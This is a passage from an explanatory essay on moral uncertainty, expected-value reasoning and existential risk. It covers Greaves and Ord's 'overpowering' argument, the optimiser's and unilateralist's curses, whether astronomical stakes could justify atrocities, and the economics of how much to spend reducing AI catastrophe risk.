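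On a third approach, every theory comes in many versions that rank options identically but differ in how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of someone who used to think that animals matter far less than humans and now suspects that all animals are equal. She might conclude that animals matter much more than she thought, or that humans matter much less. These are different theories, and she can have some credence in each.

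The same is true of future people. On one version of the total view, they matter as much as the donor thought present people did. On a second version, everyone matters only a thousandth as much as that. The second version lowers the total view's scores to 1,000 for risk reduction and 1 for bednets, so bednets score higher overall, by about 900 to 109. But this version is odd, since people who come to believe that future generations count don't usually decide that their neighbours count for less. And even if she thinks it nine times as likely as the first, the first still adds 1% × 1,000,000 = 10,000 to the score for risk reduction, which is enough to beat bednets.

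### Does a small credence in the total view settle the matter?

Greaves and Ord show that this is a general pattern. As the number of possible future people grows, the stakes in preventing extinction keep growing on the total view, while on most rival theories they stay below some limit. On the average view, each extra person matters less and less, and on presentism, a person-affecting view, only past and present people count. So for any credence in the total view above zero, that view determines the answer if the possible future population is large enough. Greaves and Ord describe the total view as "overpowering" its rivals.

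In one example, everyone alive can give up 0.1% of their lifetime well-being to reduce the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. If 7 billion people live in each century for a million years, there will be 7 × 10^13 future lives. On the total view, the reduction in risk is then worth 700 million lives, while the sacrifice loses well-being equivalent to 7 million lives, so the net gain is 693 million. That is 99 times the loss on the person-affecting view. Someone should therefore favour the sacrifice if her credence in the total view is more than about 1% of her credence in the person-affecting view. For a plan to settle 100,000 planets, the threshold is about 1 in 100 million.

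These thresholds are based on the assumption that the theories assign the same value to helping existing people. If one instead gives the theories equal influence, the total view can still overpower the others in some cases, but Greaves and Ord leave open whether it does so in realistic ones.

The thresholds also depend heavily on the facts. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures for a future of 10^14 lives, spending $100 on AI safety does as much good as saving 100 lives on the total view, and 0.008 lives if only present people count. The same $100 spent on bednets saves 0.025 lives. AI safety then has the higher expected choiceworthiness if the donor's credence in the total view is above about 1 in 6,000. But if existential risk stays at 20% a century forever, the value of AI safety on the total view falls to 0.05 lives, and the donor's credence has to be above about 40%. Moral uncertainty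 therefore does little to answer the worry that existential risk may never fall.

This argument gives people a reason to act as if the total view were true, even if they think it is probably false. It provides no evidence for the view itself, and it can look like fanaticism about theories. Greaves and Ord agree that a minute credence that setting cats on fire is good shouldn't control anyone's decisions. But they think the extinction case is more like buying fire insurance, because the total view is a serious theory and an honest enquirer should probably have at least 1% credence in it or closely related views.

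This reply is good for the extinction example, where the threshold is about 1%, but much less convincing when the threshold is 1 in 100 million. The donor's moral doubts also combine with her factual ones. If $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and the total view has a 10% chance of being true, the chance that the money prevents the catastrophe and the total view is true is one in a million.

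The method also leads to a version of the repugnant conclusion. Someone with 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a critical-level theory with a level of 10 should act as if she had 50% credence in a critical level of 2. For any population of superb lives, a large enough population living just above that level has more expected value, however small her credence in such theories. Greaves and Ord admit that this looks more like Pascal's mugging than like insurance. They would change the method only for extreme cases, though they don't think it unreasonable to reject it altogether.

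Their analysis is also limited to theories that rank all outcomes and put numbers on the differences. This excludes the more careful kind of neutrality about extra lives, which leaves gaps in the ranking. MacAskill and colleagues give an example of the trouble such gaps can cause. Suppose someone is 99.99% sure of utilitarianism and has 0.01% credence in a theory on which nobody's well-being is comparable with anyone else's. If she may fill the gaps in the second theory with any numbers she likes, she can't even conclude that saving a hundred lives is better than curing another person's headache. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this result by giving the two theories equally spread-out scores, the approach that makes it hardest for one theory to overpower the other. So a donor who mainly believes in the careful kind of neutrality can't assume that a little credence in the total view settles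 the question.

Rozendal (2019) points out in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future* that the total view isn't the only theory whose stakes grow with the size of the future. Suppose survival leads to 10^14 good lives and 10^12 miserable ones. On the total view, this future is clearly worth having. But someone might have 90% credence in the total view and 10% in a theory on which each miserable life counts for a thousand times as much as a good one. The expected weight of a miserable life is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.9, so the expected value of survival is slightly negative. A larger future with the same mix of lives would have an even lower expected value.

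MacAskill and colleagues argue that moral uncertainty gives extra weight to suffering, because some plausible theories say it matters more than happiness and none say it matters less. How much extra weight depends on how confident someone is in each theory, and they stress that people can't skip working this out. Someone who appeals to moral uncertainty to defend the priority of survival has to explain why the theories that favour survival deserve more attention than those that count against it.

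### Could one follow the most likely theory, or hold a vote?

The simplest alternative is to follow one's favourite theory, the one in which one has the most credence. The donor would then choose bednets, and a 10% credence in the total view would make no difference.

But the answer depends on how one counts theories. Her 90% credence in "a person-affecting view" probably covers several versions. If it divides equally among ten, each has 9%, and the total view becomes her favourite with 10%. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend following the favourite theory, count two theories as one only if a person is certain that their recommendations to her will never differ. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this would leave people with a tiny credence in any single theory. In their example, someone has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 theories that give priority to the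 worse off. That person would have to follow utilitarianism even when what it recommended was wrong according to all 98 others.

She could instead choose the *option* that is most likely to be right. This gives the same answer however she divides up the theories, and she would again buy bednets. But it ignores how much is at stake. Susan, another of the book's characters, thinks there is a 50% chance that the welfare of chimpanzees matters, and she has three options. The first is permissible if their welfare doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does, and the second is the reverse. The third is slightly wrong either way, yet it seems sensible to choose it, even though Susan is certain that it isn't the best option.

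Bostrom and Ord have suggested imagining a moral parliament, in which each theory gets delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote. Our donor's parliament would have ten delegates for the total view and ninety for the person-affecting view. If they voted only on where to send $10,000, bednets would get all of it. But if they also had to settle her diet, career and politics, the ten could give way on matters they thought minor in return for some of the money. She might end up giving $9,000 to bednets and $1,000 to risk reduction.

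The delegates don't need a common unit of value, since each only has to know which trades they would accept. That makes a parliament attractive to someone who rejects both rows of results in the table. But the outcome depends on the rules, such as which decisions the delegates consider together and what happens if they can't agree. It is also hard to say why a person ought to follow the outcome of those rules rather than slightly different ones.

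### Does moral uncertainty matter at all?

Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, thinks all these proposals start from a mistake. In Harman's example, Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. He then hears speeches arguing that teaching women to drive is gravely wrong, and comes to think there is a 10% chance that the speaker is right. If the supposed wrong is serious enough, maximising expected choiceworthiness requires Bob to break his promise. Harman thinks he should teach Sue to drive, and that she could reasonably resent him if he didn't.

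Harman's general argument is about blame. If people ought to act on their moral credences, then someone who is certain of a false moral view ought to act on it, and isn't blameworthy for doing so. But Max, who sincerely believes that loyalty to his Mafia family requires him to kill innocent people, is clearly blameworthy. So Harman concludes that what a person should do depends on her beliefs about the non-moral facts and on which moral theory is true, and that her moral beliefs are usually irrelevant.

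Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, replies that the relevant credences are the ones a person ought to have given her evidence, which may differ from the ones she has. This helps with Bob's case, because a few speeches are poor evidence that women shouldn't drive. It helps less with people who have thought carefully and still reached the wrong view, and Harman insists that there are many of them because ethics is hard.

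Harman's view is more plausible for murder than for population ethics. Max knows that he is killing innocent people, and most people think that is enough to condemn him. But if consequentialism and the total view are true, her view seems to imply that a philosopher who rejects the total view after decades of studying the subject, and therefore neglects extinction, is blameworthy for both the belief and the neglect. That seems harsh, given that every known theory of population has serious problems. Harman's view also gives the donor no way to choose until she knows which theory is true.

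### How do absolute constraints fit in?

MacAskill and colleagues consider Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, on which saving the lives is worth 10 and the lie costs 0.01. He has 1% credence in a theory that forbids lying absolutely. If that theory scores the lie at minus infinity, the lie's expected choiceworthiness is

0.99 × 9.99 + 0.01 × (−∞) = −∞

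so Doug must let ten people die. The same would be true if his credence in the absolute ban were one in a billion. In practice, he should also have a little credence in a theory on which it is absolutely wrong *not* to save the ten. Both options then score minus infinity and the framework can't tell him anything.

MacAskill and colleagues point out that infinite values cause the same problem when people are uncertain only about facts, such as whether there is a heaven. They also suggest two ways to limit this problem. One is to treat the absolute theory as only a ranking, which places lying below not lying but doesn't specify by how much. People can then combine it with other theories using a voting rule that gives each option points based on its place in the ranking.

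The other option is to let the two theories agree about how bad a lie is, instead of how good it is to save a life. The absolutist still thinks that lying matters infinitely more than saving lives, but only because lives count for almost nothing on this scale. For the utilitarian, saving ten people is worth 1,000 lies, so Doug's lie has a net value of 999. He should tell it if his credence in this version of utilitarianism is more than 1/999 of his credence in the absolute ban. (The book has 99, which would be right if the lie had a disvalue of 0.1.) The book acknowledges that it seems more natural for the theories to agree about saving lives, but Doug needs only a little credence in the alternative to justify lying.

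Finite constraints have the opposite problem, because astronomical stakes can outweigh them. Suppose that killing one innocent person would reduce the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, which is worth a billion lives if the future holds 10^14. Someone is 99% sure of a theory on which the killing is as bad as a million deaths and future people don't count. She has 1% credence in a consequentialism that includes the total view. The killing scores 0.01 × 10^9 − 0.99 × 10^6, or about 9 million, so under the framework she should kill. Most people who are 99% sure that an act is terribly wrong will see this as a reason to distrust the framework.

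These problems hardly affect a donor choosing between charities, but they matter much more for a government considering violence or repression to prevent a catastrophe.

### Does uncertainty about values favour survival?

In his 2013 paper on existential risk as a global priority, Bostrom gives a separate argument that doesn't depend on comparing theories. People today may be badly confused about what is valuable. If humanity survives, later generations can learn more and act on what they learn, while extinction would permanently remove that chance. So someone who is deeply uncertain about ultimate values should want to keep humanity's options open.

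The value of keeping options open depends on whether later generations would use them well. Suppose the civilisation humanity is heading towards is equally likely to be worth 100 or −100, and nobody can yet tell which. If later generations would always recognise a bad future and replace it with one worth 0, survival has an expected value of 50. If they would do so only one time in ten, its expected value falls to 50 − 45 = 5, and if they would never do so, it is 0.

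One in ten may be too high, because the civilisations that most need to change course are probably the least likely to. Survival also gives people with bad values more power to do harm. Rozendal calls the option value of reducing extinction risk "neither clearly positive, nor big".

Bostrom's argument partly allows for this, since he wants to preserve a humanity that is inclined to use its powers wisely. But that is a reason to protect free debate and reversible institutions as well as prevent extinction. The argument for survival is most convincing for someone torn between the total view and neutrality about happy lives, since a future of happy people would be very good on the first view and no loss on the second. It is much weaker for someone who fears the future will contain terrible suffering.

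## Should people act by calculating expected value?

A consequentialist can think that the right act is the one with the most expected value and still advise people not to calculate expected value before they act. Consequentialism is a standard of rightness, meaning an account of what makes acts right. The best decision procedure, or method of choosing, is whichever gives the best results when real people use it.

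### When is it better not to calculate?

Sidgwick argued that even if happiness is the ultimate standard, it doesn't follow that people should always aim at it, because they may produce more of it by acting from other motives. For example, friends won't confide much in someone who keeps their secrets only while doing so has the higher expected value.

R. M. Hare developed the idea in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He thought that people should usually follow simple principles, such as keeping promises, and feel bad about breaking them. They should reason about consequences mainly to choose these principles and to settle conflicts between them. An archangel with unlimited knowledge and no bias could calculate all the time, but humans have little time, know little and easily persuade themselves that whatever suits them is for the best.

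In a 1984 paper on alienation, Peter Railton imagined a husband, Juan, who makes an extra trip to see his wife because she is feeling low. Juan would have done more good by donating the fare towards a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton argues that Juan may have acted wrongly by the consequentialist standard and still have the character a consequentialist should want him to have, because people who can't put their loved ones first probably do less good over a lifetime.

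These are good reasons not to calculate expected value in a marriage, but they are much weaker for a foundation deciding how to spend $1 billion. The foundation has months to decide and no promises to break, and intuition doesn't help it distinguish 10^14 lives from 10^18. The main argument against its relying on these calculations is that they tend to go wrong in predictable ways.

### The optimiser's curse

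*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 on average, so whoever picks that option should expect to get 0.85 less than estimated. With ten options the gap is about 1.5, and with a hundred about 2.5. The disappointment was smaller in simulations where the options' true values were further apart, and this still held after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their simulated figures.

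The curse makes people favour options they know little about. Suppose a donor compares one well-studied charity with nine speculative projects, and each of the ten would actually save 10 lives with her money. Her estimate for the charity is typically off by 1 life, and her estimates for the projects by 10. The best-looking project will then appear to save about 25 lives, and the charity will look best less than 1% of the time.

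Greaves and MacAskill's figures for what $100 can do fit this pattern. Of the options still open, AI safety has the highest estimate and the least hard evidence to support it. One would expect this if the estimate were badly inflated, but also if AI safety were really the best option.

### How much should people shrink an estimate?

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what one would have believed about the option before making the estimate. If the prior and the errors both follow normal distributions, the corrected value is

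(prior mean × error variance + estimate × prior variance) / (prior variance + error variance)

Suppose that most options of some kind are worth about 0, with a variance of 1, and that someone makes a very rough estimate of 100, with an error variance of 99. The corrected value is

(0 × 99 + 100 × 1) / (1 + 99) = 1

so 99% of the apparent value disappears. If the error variance were only 1, the corrected value would be 50.

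Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, used this formula in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), though he didn't mention the optimiser's curse by name, as Coverage Critic (2019) points out. He was arguing partly against the claim that charities working to prevent extinction must be the best because any imaginable chance of success would be enough. He compares a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second more. A beer-rating site handles such cases by giving every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average, which was 3.66 at the time. On that formula, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

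Karnofsky also applies the correction to Pascal's mugging. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims that an act is worth X, with an error whose standard deviation is also X. The corrected value is X/(X² + 1), which falls from about 0.1 when X is 10 to about 0.001 when X is 1,000. Assuming a 99.99% chance that such a claim is worthless only divides X by 10,000, so a large enough X makes up for it, even though many people think this assumption is cautious.

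The result depends on the prior, and people disagree about which prior is right. In the comments on the GiveWell post, Toby Ord agreed that raw estimates need adjusting, but denied that a normal or log-normal prior suits Pascal's mugging. He added that even health programmes don't quite fit a log-normal curve, since some do net harm and others save more money than they cost. Another commenter, David Barry, took a published estimate that treating a parasitic disease saves a life for $100, and assumed that this was better than the results of 95% of charities treating the disease. A typical charity would then save a life for about $4,500 if the cost-effectiveness of most of them varies by a factor of 10,000, but for about $260 if it varies by a factor of 10.

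The assumptions in the first worked example imply that raw estimates have a standard deviation of 10, so an estimate of 100 would turn up less than once in 10^22 attempts. Anyone who got that estimate should suspect that the prior was too narrow or that the errors were larger than they had thought.

The shape of the prior matters even more for existential risk. Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply that, with 10^14 future lives, AI safety is 4,000 times as good as bednets. Suppose the prior is normal on a logarithmic scale and centred on the two being equally good, and that the estimate is typically off by a factor of 100 in either direction. The table shows how many times as good as bednets AI safety is after the correction.

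| Standard deviation of the prior | Median | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A factor of 10 | 5 | 44 |
| A factor of 100 | 63 | 12,700 |

With the wider prior, AI safety is probably much less good than the estimate implied, but its *expected* value is three times as high because there is a small chance that it is millions of times as good as bednets. So a donor who maximises expected value can apply the correction faithfully and end up more committed to the speculative option.

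Russell (2022) gets a similarly awkward result in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*. Suppose half of all muggers have a 10^-16 chance of being honest and half have a 10^-20 chance. Pascal always forms an impression of which kind he has met, but his impressions don't help him tell them apart. Each mugger promises just enough for the deal to look worth 1.5 times Pascal's wallet. If the mugger seems to be the more honest kind, the true average chance is half what Pascal thinks, so the deal is worth 0.75 wallets and he should refuse. If the mugger seems to be the less honest kind, the average chance is about 5,000 times what he thinks, so the deal is worth 7,500 wallets. Pascal should therefore plan to accept deals only from muggers who seem less honest. Russell also finds that if people's errors are normally distributed on a log-odds scale, which suits tiny probabilities, the correction shrinks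 large estimates by a finite factor, so a large enough prize can still make up for it.

Choosing a prior is easier when there are many similar options with known results. A statistics blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and a paper by the blogger a year later both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate the prior from the spread among the options. Health charities come close to providing many similar options with known results, but attempts to prevent extinction don't, because nobody has a record of how well past attempts worked.

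Karnofsky doesn't think people can usually make the correction formally. He relies partly on intuition, and gives more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of argument support. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for the post and now runs Anthropic, wrote in the comments that expected value is fine as a goal but often not as an "operating framework". He compared detailed calculations to explaining the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle on Earth. He also doubted that he would ever face a meaningful choice between a charity for existential risk and one for poverty, because most of the threats seemed too distant or too poorly understood to act on.

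Karnofsky later ran Open Philanthropy, which became a major funder of work on AI risk, so someone can be sceptical of taking expected value estimates literally and still support such work. But they should usually give more weight to better evidence about whether a project works than to a larger estimate of the number of future lives. A calculation can still show which inputs matter and whether an option is worth investigating.

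### The unilateralist's curse

A related problem arises when several people can each take the same risky step without the others' consent. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named it the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. Suppose 11 research groups have each worked out how to make a virus more contagious and must decide whether to publish. All of them want what is best for the world. Publishing would have a value of −1, but each group's estimate of that value has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, and each group will publish if its estimate is positive.

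Any one group has a 16% chance of making this mistake. The chance that at least one of the 11 does so is

1 − 0.84^11 ≈ 85%

so publication is likely even though most of the groups will almost certainly judge it harmful. Once one group publishes, the others' restraint makes no difference. If the groups voted instead and followed the majority, the chance of publication would be about 0.4%.

Groups that can't meet can still allow for the unilateralist's curse. If only one group is in favour, it can ask why others with similar evidence and aims have held back, and treat their restraint as evidence that its own estimate is too high. The effect is smaller if all the groups share the same data and make the same mistakes. It can also work in the opposite direction. If publishing were worth +1 but every group had a veto, at least one would block it 85% of the time. So people shouldn't always be cautious,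 but a well-meaning group shouldn't treat its own calculation as sufficient when others could have acted and chose not to.

### Could astronomical stakes justify serious harm?

Suppose a government believes that killing a million innocent people would cut the risk of extinction by one in ten million. With 10^14 future lives, the cut is worth 10 million lives in expectation, so someone who accepts the total view and maximises expected value has to approve. With 10^24 future lives, a cut of one in 10^17 would be worth as much. Nobody could check whether the killing had achieved a cut that small. Critics therefore worry about how the theory would be used in practice as well as what it implies in imaginary cases, because anyone with power and a claim about the future could use it to argue for violence.

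Lesser crimes are even easier to justify this way. If $1 billion of AI safety work does as much good as saving a billion lives, stealing the money looks like a minor wrong by comparison. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, gives Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur whom MacAskill once advised, as the most obvious example of the harm effective altruism has done. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. It isn't clear that he reasoned his way into the fraud like this, and the fraud turned out terribly by consequentialist standards too, since his customers lost their savings and the causes he supported lost their funding. But the case does show that talk of doing the most good doesn't reliably restrain people.

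Greaves and MacAskill consider a version of the charge in a footnote, where they ask whether strong longtermism justifies the guillotine if the French Revolution helped to bring about liberal democracy. They give two reasons to say no. First, constraints against such serious wrongs are plausibly absolute or nearly so, which is why their argument about duty covers only decisions where no serious constraint applies. Second, there is almost always some harmless way to do a similar amount of long-term good; France, for example, could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

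Deontologists can give the first reply, but consequentialists can't, because their theory has no constraints. The second is probably true, but someone who has to choose the best option can't settle for a similar one. Suppose a peaceful policy cuts the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and a policy that kills 1,000 people cuts it by 1% more than that. With 10^14 future lives at stake, the extra 1% saves an expected 10 million lives.

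A consequentialist who separates the standard for right action from the method for making decisions has a better reply. People who conclude that a massacre is necessary are nearly always wrong, so they will do better if they refuse even to consider one. Suppose they are right one time in a hundred, each massacre kills a million people, and a justified one saves 10 million in expectation. Over a hundred such cases, a firm rule against massacres would prevent 100 million deaths at the expense of the 10 million people the justified massacre would have saved.

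The rule seems to do more harm than good if the justified massacre would save 10 billion people in expectation and the other 99 massacres have no effect on humanity's survival. But atrocities tend to lead to wars, tyranny and distrust. With 10^14 future lives, the rule is still better if each mistaken massacre raises the risk of extinction by more than about one in a million. A larger future would increase both the benefit of the justified massacre and the harm from the mistaken ones, so it wouldn't weaken this defence. Both curses strengthen the defence, because someone who searches through enough drastic plans will find one that looks excellent by mistake, and the person who acts on it will probably be the one whose estimate is furthest off.

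*Utilitarianism and its discontents* (2017) adds that rules work partly because people are inclined to follow them for their own sake, and that confidence in the rules would otherwise collapse. But it also allows consequentialist reasoning to override the rules when the stakes are high. That exception is dangerous here because the stakes in existential risk are always high. A rule that lapses whenever someone believes humanity's survival is at stake would fail when people most need it. Two-level consequentialists should therefore want a rule without that exception, or at least one that no individual can set aside because of their own calculations.

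This doesn't address cases where the calculation is correct. The philosopher Dan Moller, quoted on Econlib, argues that appeals to good rules can't help a theory that accepts killing one's grandmother or stealing from one's children in some circumstances. He says most people don't even aspire to act that way. A reply on Econlib appeals to rule utilitarianism, which judges acts by whether they follow the rules with the best consequences. It avoids accepting such acts by changing the standard for what makes an act right.

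If a massacre really would have the best expected consequences on the evidence, a strict act consequentialist has to say that it is right and that an official who refuses to order it acts wrongly, even if he has exactly the character she would want officials to have. She can say that nobody should blame him, and that no real official could be sure enough to give the order. She can also point out that moderate deontologists accept killing one person to save billions. But they can reject killing a million people for a one-in-ten-million chance of saving the future, while she must accept it if it has the best expected consequences. Good habits can make it very unlikely that anyone acts on such a conclusion without making the conclusion false. *The train to crazy town* raises a similar doubt about effective altruists, who often want to reason like consequentialists without following the reasoning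 to its extremes.

### The 2026 dispute over utilitarians in AI

In September 2026 this became a political argument. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes attacks on the movement by US officials who oppose AI regulation, including the Department of War's slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *Bryan Caplan vs Effective Altruism* (Veit, 2026) quotes and answers the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that the harm from attempts to hold back AI would probably outweigh all the good that effective altruists had done in global health. *The problem(s) with utilitarianism* (Smith, 2026) discusses the ridicule of an essay claiming that insects matter more than people. Noah Smith thinks utilitarianism's old problems will be harder to ignore as AI advances, because the risk of extinction people should accept for a chance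 of utopia depends on how much they value survival. In defense of the movement, *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026) credits it with directing $1.4 billion to charities that should save over 340,000 lives, and with warning about AI a decade ago. The critics also disagree with one another. Hendrycks fears that utilitarians will risk human extinction for the sake of happy AIs, while the administration complains that effective altruists worry about extinction too much.

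## Are there reasons to put existential risk first without consequentialism?

The deaths of people alive now are a reason to reduce existential risk, whatever one thinks of consequentialism or of future generations. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive today, cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage points saves

0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million

lives in expectation. Whether that makes existential risk the first priority depends on what the cut costs and what else the money could do.

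### What is safety worth to people alive now?

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, 2025) that the US government should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They count any event that kills at least 5 billion people as a global catastrophe. For the next 100 years, they mostly rely on Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is at least 17%, or about 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. The average American then has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

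The constant rate may be too low for this decade. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, list forecasts that AI able to do all economically valuable work will arrive between 2027 and 2047. If all of Ord's 10% fell within the next ten years, the average American's risk would be about 6%.

US agencies price safety by what people will pay for it. If 10,000 Americans would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to save one life in expectation. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley apply it to a ten-year package that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion.

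| | Cautious assumptions | Assumptions they find more reasonable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cut in the risk of catastrophe | 0.1 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Annual discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Benefit to Americans | $646 billion | $8 trillion |
| Benefit per dollar spent | $1.60 | $20 |

About 80% of the American life-years saved would go to people already alive, so on the cautious assumptions the package is worth $517 billion to them alone. Cost-benefit analysis adds up gains across people, as consequentialists do, but a deontologist can accept it for public spending that violates nobody's rights.

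The size of the risk reduction is the least certain input. Shulman and Thornley don't model it. They ask the reader to imagine all the worlds that fit our present evidence, and find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them, a reduction of at least 0.1 percentage points. The package breaks even at about 0.06 percentage points on the cautious assumptions, which leaves little room for error, though the other assumptions leave plenty.

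Even if they are right, their argument doesn't put existential risk ahead of everything else. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save at least 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at up to $80,000 each. A cut of 0.5 points would lower the maximum cost to $16,000 each. Both are low prices for a government that will pay millions to save one American. But bednets save a life for $4,000 to $5,000, so a donor who counts everyone equally might still prefer them, at least until the best opportunities to distribute them run out. The best parts of the package, though, could be far more cost-effective than the whole.

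Counting only present people also changes which risks matter most. Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war over the next century at 5%, but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at 0.1%. If a full-scale war would kill 5 billion people, a 5% chance of one means 250 million expected deaths, about the same as a 3% chance of a pandemic that kills everyone. For someone who cares only about existential catastrophes, the pandemic risk is 30 times as important as the nuclear risk.

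### Why do Shulman and Thornley give longtermism a limited role?

Shulman and Thornley think the argument from future lives proves too much. If losing the future would be an overwhelming moral loss, a government should cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for tiny reductions in risk, such as underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. Voters wouldn't accept this for long. Shulman and Thornley therefore want longtermists to commit, in politics, to spending that passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

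They also think longtermists would lose little by doing so, because the best projects pass the test anyway and later ones add less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and, if it does, a 10% chance that it destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Suppose also that safer research would halve the first probability and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other would reduce it by only 0.25 more.

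This shows that the remaining risk might be small, but on the expected-value argument it would still be important. With 10^14 future lives, cutting the risk by a further 0.001 percentage points would save a billion lives in expectation. A longtermist who accepts the compromise therefore also needs the political argument, which is fairly strong. If present people think longtermists will sacrifice them whenever they get the chance, they have good reason to keep longtermists out of government.

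The main thing missing from the compromise is refuges, which could help a few survivors rebuild but would save almost nobody alive today. Shulman and Thornley suggest paying for refuges with money that citizens are willing to give for moral reasons. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 each a year, that would raise $1.65 billion a year. They cite a survey in which 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than today's.

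### How much would a society give up to avoid an AI catastrophe?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the pandemic of 2020. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. In his model, the best share of income *s* to spend on safety satisfies

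s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is a multiple of annual consumption, so a life worth $10 million to someone who consumes $56,000 a year has a value of about 180. With a risk of 1% and an effectiveness of only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.018, and the best share of income to spend is about 1.8%.

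The best level of spending is higher in Jones's full model because it assumes that money reduces risk more effectively. In the baseline, the existential risk is 1% over ten years, half of that risk can be removed, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Across 10 million simulations with different inputs, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP, but it is zero in a third of them.

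If the estimate of the risk is cautious enough, optimal spending in Jones's model is zero. This would be the case if the baseline risk were 0.1%, the figure Greaves and MacAskill use for the coming century. Greaves and MacAskill still find AI work worthwhile because they assume that $1 billion averts 1% of AI catastrophes, whereas in Jones's baseline the first $1 billion removes about 0.001% of the risk. There is little evidence to choose between these guesses.

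Jones also tries adding as many future people as there are people now, each with twice as much life to lose as someone alive today. This triples the stakes and raises the best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk from 15.8% to 29.5%. Spending can't rise without limit in his model, because people value consumption more as they have less of it and each extra dollar spent removes less risk.

Growiec and Prettner include an endless future but discount it. At a discount rate of 3% a year, an endless constant stream of welfare is worth only about 33 times one year's welfare. They ask what chance of immediate extinction a benevolent planner would accept in return for 30% annual economic growth. The answer depends heavily on how fast extra wealth loses its value. With the degree of risk aversion they consider realistic, the planner would accept at most a 0.28% chance. If risk aversion is lower,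 so that each doubling of consumption is equally valuable, the planner would accept up to 45%.

At that lower degree, the planner would also give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is less absurd than it sounds, because growth of 30% a year would make up for the loss in about seven years. The figure therefore reflects the assumed growth more than what anyone should give up today.

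### Could present people do better by taking the risk?

These models mostly treat AI as a way to get richer. If AI could also make people live much longer, taking the risk might be in the interests of people alive now. In slides by Jones (2025), fairly risk-averse people would accept at most about a 2% chance that AI kills everyone in return for faster growth alone, but about 25% if AI also halved mortality rates.

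Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this further. He deliberately considers only existing people, and supposes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because medicine would stop them ageing. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If the gain is only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%. In models where safety research steadily lowers the risk, he often finds that a delay of months or a few years is best.

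Few people would accept a 96% chance of death this year in exchange for a 4% chance of living 1,400 years. Bostrom allows for this in his later models by giving extra years less value when someone already has many. The gains and losses also fall on different people, since a healthy child has much more to lose from a failed launch than a dying patient. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter defends the person-affecting stance only as one possible voice in a moral parliament.

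Still, in his 2003 argument, cutting existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of over 10 million years. The same cut is worth about five months in the simple model for existing people, where 1 in 40 of them dies each year. So concern for present people supports a lot of work on making AI safe, but it doesn't support waiting for as long as safety keeps improving.

### Why would it matter that nobody comes after us?

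Everyone alive today will eventually die, even without a catastrophe. Mogensen suggests the key difference is that, without a catastrophe, other people will outlive them. Several philosophers have tried to explain why this matters without adding up those people's happiness.

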